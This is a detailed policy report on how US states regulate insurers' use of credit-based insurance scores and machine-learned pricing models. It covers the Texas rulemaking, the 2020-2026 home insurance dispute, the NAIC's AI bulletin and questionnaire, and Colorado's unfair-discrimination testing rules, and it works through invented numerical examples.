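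### Limits on the effect itself

Some states limit how much credit can affect a price or a policy instead of regulating how insurers use it. Maryland's rule lets car insurers use credit only to price new policies. If the hypothetical driver buys a policy for $1,056, then loses a job and falls behind on bills, the rule keeps the price from rising to as much as $1,980 at renewal, and the driver doesn't have to know about the rule or prove hardship. But the people the rule helps most have a reason not to shop around, since a new insurer can use their worse credit. Someone whose credit has improved may need to switch insurers to benefit.

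Oregon's rule against dropping customers because of credit does more to protect their coverage than to limit what they pay, though they can ask for a new price once a year. In Rhode Island, customers can ask for a new score every two years. The insurer must lower the price if the score is better but generally can't raise it if the score is worse.

Michigan's old arrangement, which let insurers use credit only to give discounts, restricted them very little. The invented insurer could comply by calling $1,000 its base price and giving discounts of 20 and 40 percent, and every customer would pay the same as before. Michigan's insurers had raised their base prices in much the same way.

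Idaho limits how much credit can change a premium. If an insurer uses credit to set a first price or to raise one, the premium with the worst credit factor may not be more than twice the premium with the best, with everything else equal. An insurer can't avoid the limit by raising its base price, because the ratio stays the same. The hypothetical driver's prices of $1,056 and $1,980 would be legal, at a ratio of 1.875. An insurer with price differences as large as the 400 percent that the Texas department found at one company would have to narrow them. Idaho's limit is close to the top of the range of differences in claims that the department measured. There seems to be no study of how many Idaho prices the limit changed.

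### The Texas limit that never took effect

Texas came close to adopting a much tighter limit. Its 2003 law ordered the insurance commissioner to make rules on the "allowable differences" in price due solely to credit scores. Consumer groups wanted a cap between 0 and 40 percent. The rule the department adopted in November 2003 set no numerical limit. It required only that price differences follow sound actuarial principles and that insurers file supporting data. Farmers and two other insurance groups backed the rule. AARP, Consumers Union and the Center for Economic Justice were among its opponents, who said the legislature had clearly ordered a cap.

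The Texas Department of Insurance promised to add numerical limits and did so in December, in *Subchapter U. Use of Credit Information or Credit Scores*. Credit could move a price no more than 10 percent above or below what the customer would have paid without it. Under that limit, the hypothetical driver's price would have ranged from $1,188 to $1,452, a difference of $264 instead of $924.

Both sides objected to the state's limit on credit scoring. Donald Hanson of the National Association of Independent Insurers said it "punishes people who have good credit", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Credit Score Use Limit Draws Ire* (2003). Doug Heller, a consumer advocate, thought the state should ban the practice instead of limiting it.

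The 10 percent limit that both sides were arguing about was weaker than it appeared, because an insurer that wanted a bigger price difference could ask for a variance and justify it with data. Under the limit, the highest price would have been about 1.22 times the lowest. The department found much larger differences in claims a year later, so many insurers could probably have justified a variance.

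The first proposal lapsed automatically on June 12, 2004, six months after the department made it. The department then proposed a revised *Subchapter U. Use of Credit Information or Credit Scores*, which kept the 10 percent figure and the exception but barred insurers from using a larger difference until the department allowed it. The revised rule would have worked more as a requirement for advance approval than as a cap.

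By January 2005 the commissioner, José Montemayor, had turned against the idea of a limit. In his letter to the state's leaders, in the Texas Department of Insurance's second report, he wrote that a limit would have "only visual effect", leading people to think that the state had permanently corrected the uneven impact on different groups. He also wrote that he had "no valid, objective way" to choose the number, which would be a guess about what the public would accept.

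He was right about the number, at least if the aim was to match claims, because his department's research supported differences much larger than 10 percent. But his claim that the effect was visual fits only a limit with a generous exception. He himself warned that a tight cap would raise many people's premiums, which is more than a visual effect.

A strict limit would also have narrowed the gap between groups. In the earlier invented example, insurers charged drivers with low scores $150 and those with high scores $100. Low scores were held by 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, so the groups paid $135 and $115 on average. Without scores everyone would pay $125, and a strict limit of 10 percent above or below that would allow prices of $137.50 and $112.50. The averages would become $130 and $120, halving the gap from $20 to $10. Drivers with high scores would cover the difference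 by paying $12.50 more than their claims cost.

Neither 10 percent proposal became part of the Texas rules. As of March 2025, the Texas Administrative Code's *Differences in Rates Charged Due Solely to Difference in Credit Scores* still had its November 2003 wording, including an instruction to file by March 1, 2004. Legislators kept the order to the commissioner when they moved the credit scoring law into the new chapter of the insurance code in 2005, after Montemayor's letter. The Texas Insurance Code's *Rules* still requires the commissioner to "prescribe the allowable differences", and the state still allows any difference that an insurer can support with data.

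## Why home insurance reopened the dispute, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 insurers had used credit-based insurance scores for more than two decades, and most state laws on them had hardly changed since 2003. But the public had never really accepted the scores, and when home premiums climbed, the argument about their fairness came back, this time mostly over home insurance.

### What people accept as a reason for a price

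In February 2019 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,095 adults, a sample designed to represent the country, for Barbara Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021). Each respondent considered two scenarios. In one, a car insurer wanted to predict who would file claims, so that it could charge those people more or turn them away. In the other, a lender wanted to do the same with people who would fail to repay on time. Respondents rated how fair it would be for each company to use each of 16 kinds of data, on a five-point scale from very unfair to very fair.

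Sixty-eight percent thought it was fair for the lender to use a credit report or score, but only 36 percent thought so for the car insurer. Speeding tickets showed the reverse pattern, with 75 percent accepting them in car insurance and 33 percent in lending. Half accepted a device that records how hard a driver brakes and turns, but only about 30 percent accepted one that records when or where the person drives. Grocery purchases and web browsing ranked at the bottom, alongside race and sex. So people did not object to credit data as such. They objected to using it to price car insurance. (The scale had a neutral point, so the other 64 percent did not all call it unfair.)

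Kiviat told every respondent that the company had done a statistical analysis and that each kind of data helped to predict the outcome. Because every respondent heard this, the survey can't show how much it changed their answers. Kiviat thinks it probably pushed them toward "fair", which would put approval of scores below 36 percent among people who hadn't heard it. But the assurance was not enough to make people consider a kind of data fair, since it applied equally to speeding tickets and grocery purchases and people rated them very differently.

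In written explanations of some of their ratings, a few respondents relied on the statistics, but far more reasoned about how the world works. One wrote that people who are responsible with credit are "more likely to be a responsible driver". Respondents who objected to a type of data mostly complained that it lumped together people who deserved different treatment, such as someone with medical bills and someone who simply didn't pay. One pointed out that a person who drives at night "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". Kiviat had found both concerns among legislators.

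The survey included no questions about home insurance and no information about who would pay more. It is still good evidence that most people had not accepted insurance credit scoring after about fifteen years of legal, nearly universal use.

### Why the argument moved to houses

Home insurance premiums rose 70 percent nationally between 2019 and 2025, according to a letter from Democrats in Congress that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Higher prices alone don't explain why the dispute shifted to home insurance, because car insurance also became much more expensive. Texas Appleseed (2026), an advocacy group, put the rise in average car insurance rates since 2021 at more than 55 percent.

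Homeowners with a mortgage can't easily avoid a premium increase, because lenders require them to keep the house insured. Insurers reset the premium every year, while the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage stay the same. Blonz and colleagues, the economists who studied Washington's brief ban, measured premiums as a share of monthly payments of mortgage principal and interest. The average share rose from about 12 percent in 2020 to 15 percent in 2024, and from 17 to 24 percent for people with low credit scores.

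Insurers gave credit only a little more weight than before. Homeowners with the lowest scores paid about 21 percent more than those with the highest in 2015, and about 24 percent more in 2024. But premiums had grown much larger, so a similar percentage came to a much larger sum, and people with poor credit felt the general rise in premiums more than others did.

Insurers blamed rising premiums on natural disasters and the cost of rebuilding, which also gave critics an opening, because a homeowner's credit score has no effect on hurricanes. Senator Rodney Ellis had made the same point about tornadoes in Texas in 2005. In March 2003 realtors had complained that the cost of insurance was keeping people from buying homes, and Insurance Journal (2003) quoted an industry spokesman who called their claims "unfounded" and scores "a strong predictor of insurance loss". By 2026 critics also had figures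 for how much a homeowner's credit affects the premium, which the FTC's promised study of home insurance never supplied.

### What homeowners with poor credit pay

Blonz and colleagues got their figures from companies that collect mortgage payments. Many of these companies also pay the homeowner's insurance bill, so their records show the premium, the amount of cover and the deductible, along with the borrower's credit score when the mortgage began. The economists matched the records to a commercial model that predicts each property's average yearly loss from disasters. They then sorted homeowners into five equal groups by credit score and fitted a regression:

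annual premium = credit group term + rate × predicted disaster loss + terms for deductible, cover, year and place

The credit group term is the extra amount a group pays compared with the best-scoring group when everything else in the equation is the same. Across 2015 to 2024, it was $336 a year for the lowest group before the economists added disaster risk to the equation and $354 after. It should have shrunk if people with poor credit paid more because they lived in riskier places. Insuring a home in the fifth with the most disaster risk cost about $360 more than insuring one in the fifth with the least. By 2024, the gap between the lowest and highest credit groups had reached about $550.

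The study's main strength is that it uses premiums people actually paid. But the economists did not see everything an insurer sees. People with low scores may have filed more claims in the past, live in houses in worse condition, shop around less or miss the discount for insuring a car with the same company. Washington's ban helps separate the effect of credit from these other factors, because it changed the rules on credit without changing any of them. About 70 percent of the gap there disappeared, so most of the gap in that state came from the use of credit itself. The study also leaves out condominiums and anyone whose mortgage company doesn't pay the insurance bill, including owners with no mortgage.

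Consumer groups reported a much larger figure in *Penalized* (Birss, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America and the Climate and Community Institute bought 608,105 price quotes from August 2024, covering every ZIP code and six of the largest home insurers in each state. Every quote was for the same imaginary homeowner, whose house would cost $350,000 to rebuild. Only the location and credit level changed. The three credit levels corresponded roughly to lending scores of 630, 740 and 820.

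The quote for low credit was $1,996 a year, or 99 percent, higher than the quote for high credit. The quote for average credit was $792 higher than for high credit. In percentage terms, the gap between low and high credit was widest in Pennsylvania, at 181 percent, and was 24 percent in Florida. In dollars, it was largest in Oklahoma, at $4,138.

Shopping around can account for some of the difference between $550 and $1,996. Suppose insurer A charges $1,500 for good credit and $3,500 for poor credit, while insurer B charges $1,800 and $2,200. The average penalty for poor credit is $1,200. If customers choose the cheaper company, those with good credit pay A $1,500, those with poor credit pay B $2,200, and the gap is $700. The quotes measure how much more insurers charge for poor credit, while the mortgage records measure how much more people with poor credit pay after choosing a company.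 Birss and colleagues argue that the economists' method may be inaccurate because it has to approximate insurers' complicated formulas. That may be true, but quotes for an imaginary customer who never switches overstate what many real customers pay.

Blonz and colleagues found that Washington's credit gap had returned to its old size by September 2022, soon after the ban ended. Two years later, the quotes showed a gap of only 9 percent, by far the smallest in any state that allows scores. Neither study explains the discrepancy. Angela Nelson, the director of Missouri's insurance department, disputed the figures for her state, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'Credit score penalty' doubling the cost of insurance for some, CFA reports*.

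Birss and colleagues drew two conclusions that their insurance quotes can't support. They wrote that people with low scores in safe places subsidize neighbors with better credit. A subsidy means paying more than one's own expected cost, which the quotes can't show without claims data. They also wrote that banning scores does not raise prices, because average premiums in California, Maryland and Massachusetts are about half the national average, but those states also differ from the rest in weather and price regulation.

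The critics' best argument is that credit scoring weakens the incentive to reduce disaster risk. Insurers say that high premiums in dangerous places encourage people to strengthen their houses or live elsewhere. But Graetz (2025), in *Price signals and credit penalties in the home insurance market*, used the same kind of quotes and found that a ZIP code's disaster risk accounted for only 28 percent of the variation in price. In the consumer groups' data, someone with low credit in one of the safest places in the country pays $3,028, the same as someone with high credit in a place riskier than 70 percent of the country. Blonz and colleagues add that a homeowner who borrows to pay for a stronger roof could get a lower credit score, and so a higher premium.

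### Whether they cost more to insure

Hardly any public data connect individual homeowners' scores with their claims. Most of the early studies concentrated on cars, and the main exception, the Texas insurance department's study, used home policies from 2001. Blonz and colleagues had no claims for the policies they studied, so they looked for indirect evidence, starting from a simple formula:

expected claims = chance of damage × cost of the damage × chance that the owner files a claim

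Credit could affect any of the three terms. The last one matters most for the fairness argument because it can differ between two owners of identical houses. Suppose each house has a 10 percent chance a year of a leak that costs $1,000 more than the deductible, and a 0.2 percent chance of a $200,000 fire. Both owners will claim for the fire, which adds $400 to the expected cost of each. An owner with savings claims for half of the leaks, adding $50, and an owner without savings claims for 90 percent, adding $90. The insurer expects to pay $450 for the first owner and $490 for the second. It has a real reason to charge the second owner more, although the second house is no more likely to leak or burn. But the difference is only 9 percent because the fire accounts for most of the expected cost. Whether willingness to claim can explain a 24 percent gap depends on how much of an insurer's costs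 come from small damage.

The best public evidence is a set of ZIP code averages for 2018 to 2022, which state regulators collected and the US Treasury released. Places with lower average credit scores had more claims, and the total value of those claims was higher relative to the amount of cover. Their average claim was smaller, which could be because people short of cash report minor damage or because houses there are cheaper. ZIP code averages can't show whether the people with low scores were the ones who filed.

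The economists tested two other explanations for the gap. If poor maintenance caused it, the gap should be smaller for newer houses. Among homes less than 15 years old, it was about $50 smaller, but about the same as a share of the premium. If insurers expected more exaggerated or disputed claims from people with poor credit, the gap should be wider in states where insurers spend the most on legal fights over claims, but it was not. The economists think a shortage of cash is the most likely explanation, but say their tests do not settle the question.

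If they are right, the industry's usual moral argument is weaker for homes than it seemed for cars. NAMIC, which represents mutual insurers, says that scores give insight into a customer's "decision making and responsibility". An owner who files a claim because they can't afford a plumber has not been careless. In home insurance, unlike car liability insurance, the policyholder usually decides whether to claim, so a customer's finances can affect the number of claims more.

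### Letters, bills and a committee vote

On August 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Ayanna Pressley and 18 other Democrats wrote to USAA, State Farm, Progressive, Liberty Mutual, Farmers and Allstate. The lawmakers cited the $550 and $1,996 figures and argued that insurers don't need to predict whether a customer will pay, since they can cancel the policy of anyone who doesn't. That argument doesn't address why insurers use the scores, which is to predict claims.

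The 12 questions were better. The lawmakers asked each company what multiplier it applies to every score, and whether it uses scores to handle claims or investigate fraud. They also asked whether, in states that ban scores, customers who would have scored badly file more claims and cost more. Insurers could answer this from their own records, and their answers would fill much of the gap in the public evidence. The lawmakers wanted replies by August 17, but as members of the minority party they could not compel the companies to respond.

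The industry had already responded to the research behind the letter. Scott Holeman of the Insurance Information Institute, which insurers fund, said that without scores companies might rely too much on age, location or past claims and set less accurate prices. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Having a low credit score can double your homeowners insurance cost*, he also said that scores are strongly correlated with the frequency and size of claims. The ZIP code data support his claim about frequency but not his claim about size.

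Davidson (2026) reported in *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers' use of credit scores* that seven states ban the practice. Blonz and colleagues and the consumer groups both count three states that ban it in home insurance pricing. Legislators in other states have tried to pass similar bans.

| Proposal | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 2741 (2025) | Ban scores in personal insurance | Died without a floor vote |
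| Texas SB 1644 (2025) | Make insurers update scores and adjust prices | Law |
| Georgia SB 507 (2026) | Ban credit information in accepting and pricing customers | Introduced |
| Missouri HB 2632 (2026) | Ban scores in car insurance prices | Introduced |
| Illinois rate review (2026) | Let the state review home and car rates | Law |
| Federal HR 10184 (2026) | Limit the federal consumer bureau's role in insurance | Passed committee |
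| Texas HB 1368 | Ban scores in home and car insurance from January 2028 | Pending |

None of the proposed bans appears to have become law. Texas is the clearest case because its legislature considered both a ban and a milder bill in the same session. Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2741*, sponsored by Trey Martinez Fischer, would have prohibited credit scores, and LegiPlex (2025), a bill-tracking service, shows no floor vote on it. The milder bill came from a recommendation by the state's consumer advocate for insurance, according to Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 1644*, and a Senate committee approved it 11 to 0. Illinois adopted rate review instead of a ban after large rate increases, as Hancock (2026) reported in *New laws give Insurance Department rate review authority for homeowners, auto policies*.

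A pending Texas bill, HB 1368, would stop insurers from using credit scores to decide which home and car customers to accept, how much to charge them or how to classify them (Santiago 2026, *Texas bill would kill credit scores in personal insurance pricing*). It would need to pass in the session that begins in January 2027.

In Washington, DC, the only measure to advance would help insurers. On September 16, 2026, the House Financial Services Committee approved HR 10184, which would require the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices lenders and credit bureaus, to defer to state regulators on insurance. Hemenway (2026), in *House Committee Advances to Curtail CFPB's Insurance Regulation*, notes that the 2010 law that created the bureau already excluded insurance from its authority. Insurers complained that the bureau had intruded on their business anyway, and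 the previous month trade groups had asked Congress to clarify the limits in a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The bill would change little about who regulates scores, but it would make it harder for a future bureau to step in where a state has not. The full House still has to vote on it.

### A reversal or a recurring protest

So far this looks like a recurring protest. Texas legislators proposed bans on insurance credit scoring in 2005, and a member from Dallas filed another in 2017, *H.B. No. 1490*, under the same caption as the 2025 bill. The practice survived each time. In 2025, as in 2003, legislators responded to complaints about scores by passing rules on how to use them.

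The opposition is also narrower than it was in 2002, when insurance agents led it. In 2025 and 2026 it has come from consumer groups, academics and Democrats. Realtors or mortgage lenders could take the role agents once had, since expensive insurance can stop a sale or push a borrower into default, but there is little sign yet that they have joined the campaign to end scoring.

Elections may matter more. Georgia Democrats swept the statewide offices in November 2026, and the incoming insurance commissioner has proposed changes. The R Street Institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026) attacks them from a free-market position. Commissioners in Michigan and Washington lost in court when they tried to ban scores on their own authority, so a sympathetic commissioner would probably still need the legislature to pass a bill like SB 507.

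The clearest sign of a reversal would be a lasting ban passed by the legislature of a large state where most insurers already price on credit. HB 1368 would qualify if it passed and stayed in force. Such a law would take discounts away from many voters at once, which Oregon's voters refused to do in 2006. Republican sponsorship of a ban would be another sign, as would insurers voluntarily giving credit less weight. The credit-related gap in home premiums instead widened slightly between 2015 and 2024.

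Falling prices will also test how deep the opposition goes. Home insurance rates were beginning to come down in Texas by October 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas Reports Homeowners and Auto Rate Decreases* (2026). If legislators stop introducing bills on credit scoring as premiums fall, the anger was mostly about high premiums rather than credit.

Better data could strengthen or weaken the case for credit scoring in home insurance. State regulators began collecting information from home insurers in June 2026, including premiums and canceled renewals. The next month, Morris asked the commissioners about this effort for *Regulating Insurance in the Dark*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, but most of their offices did not respond. Publishing the data would show what homeowners pay. Outsiders would also need credit scores and claims for the same policies to learn whether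 the extra premiums paid by homeowners with low scores match the extra cost of insuring them.

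## How insurance regulators responded to machine-learned models, 2014 to 2026

Between 2014 and 2016, many states stopped insurers from using price optimization, a new kind of model that set a customer's price partly by how likely that customer was to shop around. The Connecticut General Assembly (2015) described the goal as charging people the most they would tolerate before they looked for another insurer or let the policy lapse.

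Suppose two drivers each have expected claims of $600, and the insurer's ordinary formula gives both a price of $800. One compares quotes every year, while the other has renewed for ten years and didn't complain about the last increase. If a model predicts that the loyal driver would renew at $880, the insurer charges that driver $880, an extra $80 that has nothing to do with risk.

The Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to prohibit price optimization in August 2013. Maryland acted first, and its commissioner ordered companies to file, by January 1, 2015, a plan to stop using it, according to a letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2014). A law firm's list, Bressler's *Price optimization has been addressed in 18 jurisdictions to date*, shows how quickly others followed. According to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Joins Other States in Barring Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization*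 (2016), an insurer could use a customer's failure to complain about one increase to justify the next.

A good customer retention model might predict who would leave after a 10 percent premium increase more accurately than a credit-based insurance score predicts who will crash. But the rating laws allow price differences that reflect expected losses and expenses, not a customer's willingness to tolerate an increase. The NAIC (2015) used that standard as the basis for its white paper on price optimization.

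Insurers had a partial defense, because their managers had always used judgment in choosing a final rate, often somewhere between the current rate and the one that claims data supported, and software could make that judgment more consistent. Adjusting rates for individual customers was harder to defend. When a manager held down the rate for a whole territory, two identical drivers there still paid the same price, but individual adjustments could lead them to pay different prices.

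Officials banned insurers from charging customers more for their loyalty, much as officials in Michigan and Washington had tried to ban credit scoring. The credit scoring bans failed because another statute in each state allowed the practice. No statute allowed insurers to charge for loyalty, so officials could ban it under the ordinary rule against unfair discrimination.

### When no single multiplier is right

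Machine-learned models that predict claims are harder for regulators to deal with than price optimization, because they pass the test that price optimization failed but are difficult to check.

A generalized linear model (GLM) gives a regulator a table of multipliers. In its simplest form, it assumes that a poor credit score raises expected claims by the same percentage for everyone. Suppose that is false, and that four equally large groups of drivers have these average claims costs:

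| | Good score | Poor score | True effect of a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drivers | $100 | $200 | × 2.00 |
| Young drivers | $220 | $280 | × 1.27 |

The GLM that best fits these figures has a base price of $120, a multiplier of 1.67 for being young and a multiplier of 1.5 for a poor score. Its four prices are $120, $180, $200 and $300, each wrong by $20. Older drivers with good scores and young drivers with poor scores pay too much.

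A regulator could easily miss this error. Older drivers cost $300 and pay $300 (adding one driver from each cell), and young drivers cost $500 and pay $500. The totals by score match too, so the error appears only when someone looks at age and score together.

An actuary who suspects the problem can add a multiplier for that combination of factors, and the table remains readable. But somebody has to think of the combination first, and a rating plan with 15 factors has 105 possible pairs and 455 possible groups of three.

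Boosted decision trees find the combinations automatically. A decision tree sorts customers into groups using a short series of yes-or-no questions. In this example, the algorithm starts by predicting the overall average, $200, for everybody. The first tree groups drivers by whether they are young and whether their score is poor. The four groups' true costs differ from $200 by −$100, $0, +$20 and +$80. The algorithm adds only a tenth of each difference, so the predictions become $190, $200, $202 and $208. The next tree does the same with the errors that remain. After 50 trees, the largest error has shrunk from $100 to about 50 cents. With real data, small steps make the model less likely to learn patterns that arose by chance.

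With two factors, this is a roundabout way to produce four prices. With 50 factors, each tree divides customers differently, and 1,000 trees with eight groups each make 8,000 small rules. A customer's price is the sum of 1,000 of them, one from each tree. A regulator can run the model and see the prices it produces, but it has no line giving the effect of a poor credit score that the regulator could question.

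### What the explanations leave out

Importance scores, one of several ways to summarize a model like this, measure how much each factor improved the predictions. In the example, age accounts for about 60 percent of the improvement and the credit score for about 40 percent. Those figures do not show whether a poor score raises or lowers the price, or that it matters much more for older drivers. Importance scores can also mislead when factors overlap. If a model contains both the age of the oldest credit account and the average age of all accounts, some trees will use one and some the other, so each may look minor even if the length of someone's credit history matters a lot.

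Another common summary is a chart of the average prediction as one factor changes. Here it would show $160 for good scores and $240 for poor ones, a ratio of 1.5, the same misleading multiplier the GLM produced.

The usual explanations for individual customers use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Take an older driver with a poor score, whose predicted cost is $200:

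1. Start from the average, $200. Learning that the driver is older lowers the prediction to $150, and then learning about the poor score raises it by $50.
2. Take the facts in the other order. Learning about the poor score raises the prediction by $40, to $240, and learning that the driver is older then lowers it by $40.
3. Average the two. The poor score added $45 and age took off $45.

The contributions always add up exactly to the difference from the average. But a driver who reads that a poor score "added $45" would probably expect to save $45 by improving it. This driver's premium would actually fall by $100, to the $100 charged to an older driver with a good score. The explanation compares the customer with the average customer, but most people want to know what would happen if they changed something.

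For a young driver with a poor score, the same method calculates that the score added $35. So two customers with identical credit can get different explanations, both of which describe the model correctly. Neither explanation shows why people with poor scores claim more, and nobody had settled that question for the simple scores either.

### Reviewing a filed model

An NAIC task force finished the organization's first detailed guidance, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, in 2020. The guidance concentrated on GLMs for car and home insurance and listed what a reviewer might ask for, such as the sources of the data, the treatment of missing values, the statistical evidence for each variable and a comparison of predictions with claims not used to fit the model. Later appendices adapted the list to tree-based models, for which reviewers need other information, including the number and depth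 of the trees.

The guidance doesn't bind any state. It suggested that reviewers seek a rational explanation of how a variable relates to the risk of loss, meaning a plausible account that an educated layperson could follow. Insurers did not have to prove causation. Kiviat had found that lawmakers wanted something similar from credit scores.

Shapo, a former regulator who defends the predictive standard, thinks the law doesn't support such requests. He cites a 1983 Florida case in which the insurance commissioner tried to ban the use of sex, marital status and school achievement, arguing that they did not cause losses. The appeals court rejected the ban, holding that the most equitable factors are the most actuarially sound ones. In July 2020, NCOIL passed a resolution urging the NAIC not to intrude on legislators' role.

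Shapo is probably right that a commissioner could not reject a well-supported factor only because its explanation was weak. Asking for an explanation is still useful, since a company that can't offer even a plausible one has more reason to check its data for an error or a proxy for something forbidden. Tree models are harder to explain because a variable may raise the price for some customers and lower it for others.

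Insurers can avoid part of this problem by privately using a tree model to find interactions, then adding the few important ones to a GLM. In the example, that would mean filing one extra multiplier for older drivers with poor scores. The filed model is readable, although the tree model used to find the interactions may not be.

Regulators' capacity to read all these filings is another limit. The NAIC slide deck *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* describes an experiment that gave a language model a sample filing with modeling errors and small typos. The first objection in the slides' list of possible reactions is confidentiality, which would apply to most real filings.

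### The 2023 bulletin

On December 4, 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of artificial intelligence. A commissioner who issues it tells insurers to keep a written program for the responsible use of AI systems, covering governance, risk management, internal controls and systems they buy from others. The commissioner also tells them to expect questions about that program during an investigation or examination.

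Alaska and New Hampshire were the first states to adopt the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, and Connecticut became the third in February 2024 (JD Supra, 2024). By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, DC, had adopted it (Mills, 2026). The NAIC (2026) keeps the official list.

NCOIL's model law on credit scoring took nearly a decade to reach 28 states. The bulletin spread faster, partly because a commissioner can issue it without a legislative vote. For the same reason, it can't add much to the law. Its central term, "adverse consumer outcome", means a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates existing insurance standards. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* reported that a proposed NAIC approach deliberately left "bias" and "harm" undefined and relied on that term instead.

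*Switching Sides* (Hilton 2025) quotes critics who called the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance". The parts on documentation and testing are fairly specific, but the criticism is reasonable when applied to prices. A company can follow the bulletin carefully and still not know how large a racial difference in prices its model may produce.

### A questionnaire for examiners

The NAIC drafted a set of questions to help examiners find out what companies actually do, since a written program shows only what they intend to do. The set was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Most sent it to between one and ten insurers, and two sent it to more, according to the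 minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

The fifth draft, in an August packet also titled *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts:

- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems and models the insurer uses in each part of its business, including marketing, pricing, claims and fraud detection.
- Exhibit B asks for the insurer's written program and how it checks that the program works.
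- Exhibit C asks about individual high-risk models, including their limitations, how the company tested them and when it last did so.
- Exhibit D lists kinds of data, such as insurance scores, driving behavior, social media, facial analysis and voice analysis, and asks where each came from.

The draft treats GLMs as machine learning because they too can cause unfair discrimination, so a 1990s credit scorecard built with a GLM would count as AI. Insurers report GLMs, generative models and other models separately, so an examiner can see whether a company uses anything newer than a GLM. The draft also lists price optimization as a possible use of AI in pricing, a decade after many states acted against it.

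The questionnaire has two weaknesses. The insurer sets the criteria for a high-risk model, so an examiner who relies on Exhibit C alone may never learn of a model that the insurer rated as safe. Exhibit A now includes a request for an inventory of models, which helps. The answers are also confidential. Most states kept filed scoring models confidential too, and the public learned very little from them.

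The trial has produced few results so far. The regulators found that AI use varied widely among insurers and that some of the questionnaire's questions and definitions were unclear. The states have not published counts of models or of problems they found. The working group planned to consider a final version of the questionnaire at the NAIC's fall meeting, which *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) listed for November 14 to 17 in Dallas.

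In August, regulators also heard from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength. He said companies typically told him that they did not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitored it if they did. When he asked about governance, the most consistent answer was that a human was involved, but he had seen little documentation of this. He suggested that examiners ask for a case where a person challenged the system's result and changed it, and he called a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change "weak evidence".

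### Colorado makes insurers answer for results

Colorado went further than the NAIC by passing a statute, Senate Bill 21-169, in 2021. It bars insurers from using external consumer data (information from outside the traditional application), or algorithms and predictive models that use such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender identity.

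The important part is the definition. Under the Colorado law, a model can discriminate unfairly without any intent if three things are true:

1. The data or model correlates with a protected trait such as race.
2. Its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
3. The negative outcome exceeds what the link to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs, would justify.

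The third condition separates this law from a ban on disparate impact. In the earlier invented example, insurers using scores charged group A an average of $135 and group B $115, because more people in group A had low scores and people with low scores did cost more to insure. Colorado's definition would allow that difference. If group A paid an average of $136 when its scores justified only $135, the extra dollar would be the kind of difference the law covers.

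The law left the details to the insurance commissioner, who had to work them out with insurers and consumers for each type of insurance. The first rule, Regulation 10-1-1, set governance requirements for life insurers from November 2023. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft rule on testing for racial differences. The draft had apparently not become binding by August 2025, when the division next expanded its rules, but it is the most concrete American proposal for how to do such testing in insurance.

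Life insurers generally don't know their applicants' race. The draft told those that used external data to estimate it from each applicant's first name, surname and address, with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that there are only two groups:

- Of the people with the applicant's surname, 60 percent are white and 40 percent are Black.
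- The applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 6 in 10,000 of its Black people.
- The applicant's first name belongs to 2 in 1,000 white people and 1 in 1,000 Black people.

Multiplying the figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 1.2 for white and 0.4 × 6 × 1 = 2.4 for Black. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 2.4 / 3.6, or 67 percent.

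The insurer would then compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants, controlling for policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use. If a difference was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which external data contributed to it. For prices, the threshold was a 5 percent difference in the premium per $1,000 of cover. If the differences were smaller, the insurer would not have to test further.

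Errors in the race estimates make real differences look smaller. Suppose an insurer's approval rate is 6 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. If 80 percent of the people whom the method labels Black are Black, and 5 percent of those it labels white are Black, the measured difference is 6 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 4.5 points, and the insurer would pass the test. This calculation assumes that the mislabeled people are typical of their groups, but this kind of underestimate is a known problem. The FTC's estimate of the proxy effect in credit scores also shrank when the agency used less precise data on race.

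The choice of what to measure matters even more than the threshold. The FTC found that using scores raised Black drivers' predicted claims by 10 percent, of which about 1 point was a proxy effect. A 5 percent threshold would flag credit scoring if applied to the whole increase, but not if applied only to the proxy effect. Colorado's draft called for measuring the whole difference first and then looking for its causes. This fits the law's definition reasonably well, since a large difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

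In August 2025 Colorado's insurance commissioner extended the governance rule to car insurance and health benefit plans. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) dates the first draft of the change to December 2024. The rule took effect on October 15, 2025. Insurers had to submit progress reports that December and comply fully by July 1, 2026, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries in property and car insurance.

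The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires oversight by the company's board and a framework for managing risk, and includes reporting and confidentiality provisions. According to AAIS's *Colorado Amends 3 CCR 702-10* (2025), a compliance alert from an insurance advisory organization, the framework is supposed to establish whether an insurer's data and models may cause unfair discrimination. Because there is no binding test for car insurance, car insurers have to decide for themselves how to check for such discrimination.

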